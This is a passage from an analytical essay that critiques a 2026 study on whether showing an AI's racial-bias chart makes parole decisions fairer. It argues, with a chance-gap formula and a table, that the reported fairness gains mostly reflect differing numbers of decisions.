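The person's skill and the AI's error rate are the same in both calculations. The whole improvement comes from knowing where the AI fails.

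People can easily learn how often an AI is wrong without learning where it goes wrong. They can keep a rough count of its mistakes by noticing each time it contradicts something obvious. To learn where it fails, they have to think of the right categories and sort the mistakes into them. No one would naturally keep track of "samples with slightly more light cells than dark", and a nurse might not keep track of patients' ages without a reason to suspect that age matters.

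None of the three experiments tested a warning that named the kind of sample. Such a warning would presumably work better, but an organisation can write one only after it has found the bias. The main advantage of a general warning is that an organisation can give it from the start.

### Displaying the bias itself

If an organisation has measured an AI's bias against a group, it could show that bias beside each recommendation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried this with 48 people in the United States, half of them Black and half white. The participants used profiles of people who had committed crimes to decide whether to grant them parole. The researchers built the profiles from records of defendants in Florida, but made copies with the race and sex changed so that neither was related to criminal history or reoffending.

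Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations, and 32 with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The chart showed how large the bias was, which group it disadvantaged, and how much each feature, such as prior crimes, contributed to it. The order of these three parts varied across participants.

Participants were about equally accurate alone (60.2%), with the AI (59.4%) and with the chart (59.8%). But the gap between each participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points alone to 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that showing people the AI's bias made their decisions fairer.

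The chart had no real bias to reveal. The researchers simulated the AI so that it recommended parole equally often for people who would reoffend and people who would not, which made its advice no better than chance. They generated the bias scores at random, and it is hard to see how such scores could have helped anyone correct a bias. They chose this design to keep control of the experiment, and they acknowledge that the results may not apply to a real, accurate AI.

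The small number of decisions is a more serious problem. The researchers measured each gap without regard to its direction, so a participant who did better on white candidates could not cancel out one who did better on Black candidates. A gap measured this way is almost never zero, even for someone with no bias. In the first part, each participant judged only four candidates of each race, so getting one more right in one group than in the other by chance would make a gap of 25 points. With 16 candidates in each group, one extra correct answer makes a gap of about 6 points.

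If a participant is right 60% of the time on both groups and each decision is independent, the average gap that chance produces with m decisions per group is about:

0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ m)

The square root is the typical spread of the difference between the two groups, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives the average size of that difference, ignoring direction. The table compares the results with participants' actual gaps, in percentage points.

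| Condition | Decisions per group | Gap expected by chance | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 28 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| With AI | 8 | 20 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| With AI and bias chart | 16 | 14 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

An exact calculation gives nearly the same figures (27, 19 and 14). People who had no racial bias and were unaffected by the chart would therefore have shown much the same decline. The observed gaps are slightly smaller than chance alone would produce. One likely reason is that the decisions were not fully independent. Half the candidates of each race reoffended, so someone who denied parole to everyone, for example, would be right about exactly half of each group and show no gap.

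The gap between men and women shrank just as much as the racial one, although the chart showed only racial bias and nobody had mentioned sex. We would expect this if the gaps shrank because people made more decisions, but not if the chart made them fairer about race.

Before the study, Daish and colleagues ran a simulation on synthetic data to check whether the different numbers of decisions would distort the results. They report that the variation this introduced was not significant, but they don't give the size of the gaps in the simulation. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, in which the expected gap halves between the first part and the last. They could settle the matter with their existing data by drawing eight decisions at random from each participant's 32 and measuring the gap again.

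Their evidence that the chart improved performance has a similar weakness. On average, 45.3% of the people a participant denied parole went on to reoffend when the participant worked alone, compared with 62.8% with the chart. But half of all the candidates reoffended, so anyone who made more than half their decisions correctly must have denied parole to more reoffenders than non-reoffenders. An average of 45.3% is therefore hard to reconcile with 60% accuracy. The average could be that low if participants who denied parole to nobody were given a score of zero. Denying parole to nobody would be more likely over eight decisions than over 32.

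The chart's one clear effect was to make the software harder to use. The software's usability score fell from 72.8 out of 100 with the AI alone to 65.2 with the chart. Even after a video explaining the chart, participants could identify how biased the AI was 65% of the time and which group it disadvantaged 60% of the time. The chart did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI (58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it).

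The idea still deserves a proper test, because a chart like this shows people where the AI tends to make mistakes, which a general warning does not. Participants would need an AI that was usually right but made most of its mistakes about one group, and a chart that showed this accurately. They would also need to make the same number of decisions with the chart as without it. Researchers could then count how many of the AI's wrong recommendations people rejected for the group it disadvantaged, and how many of its correct ones they rejected.
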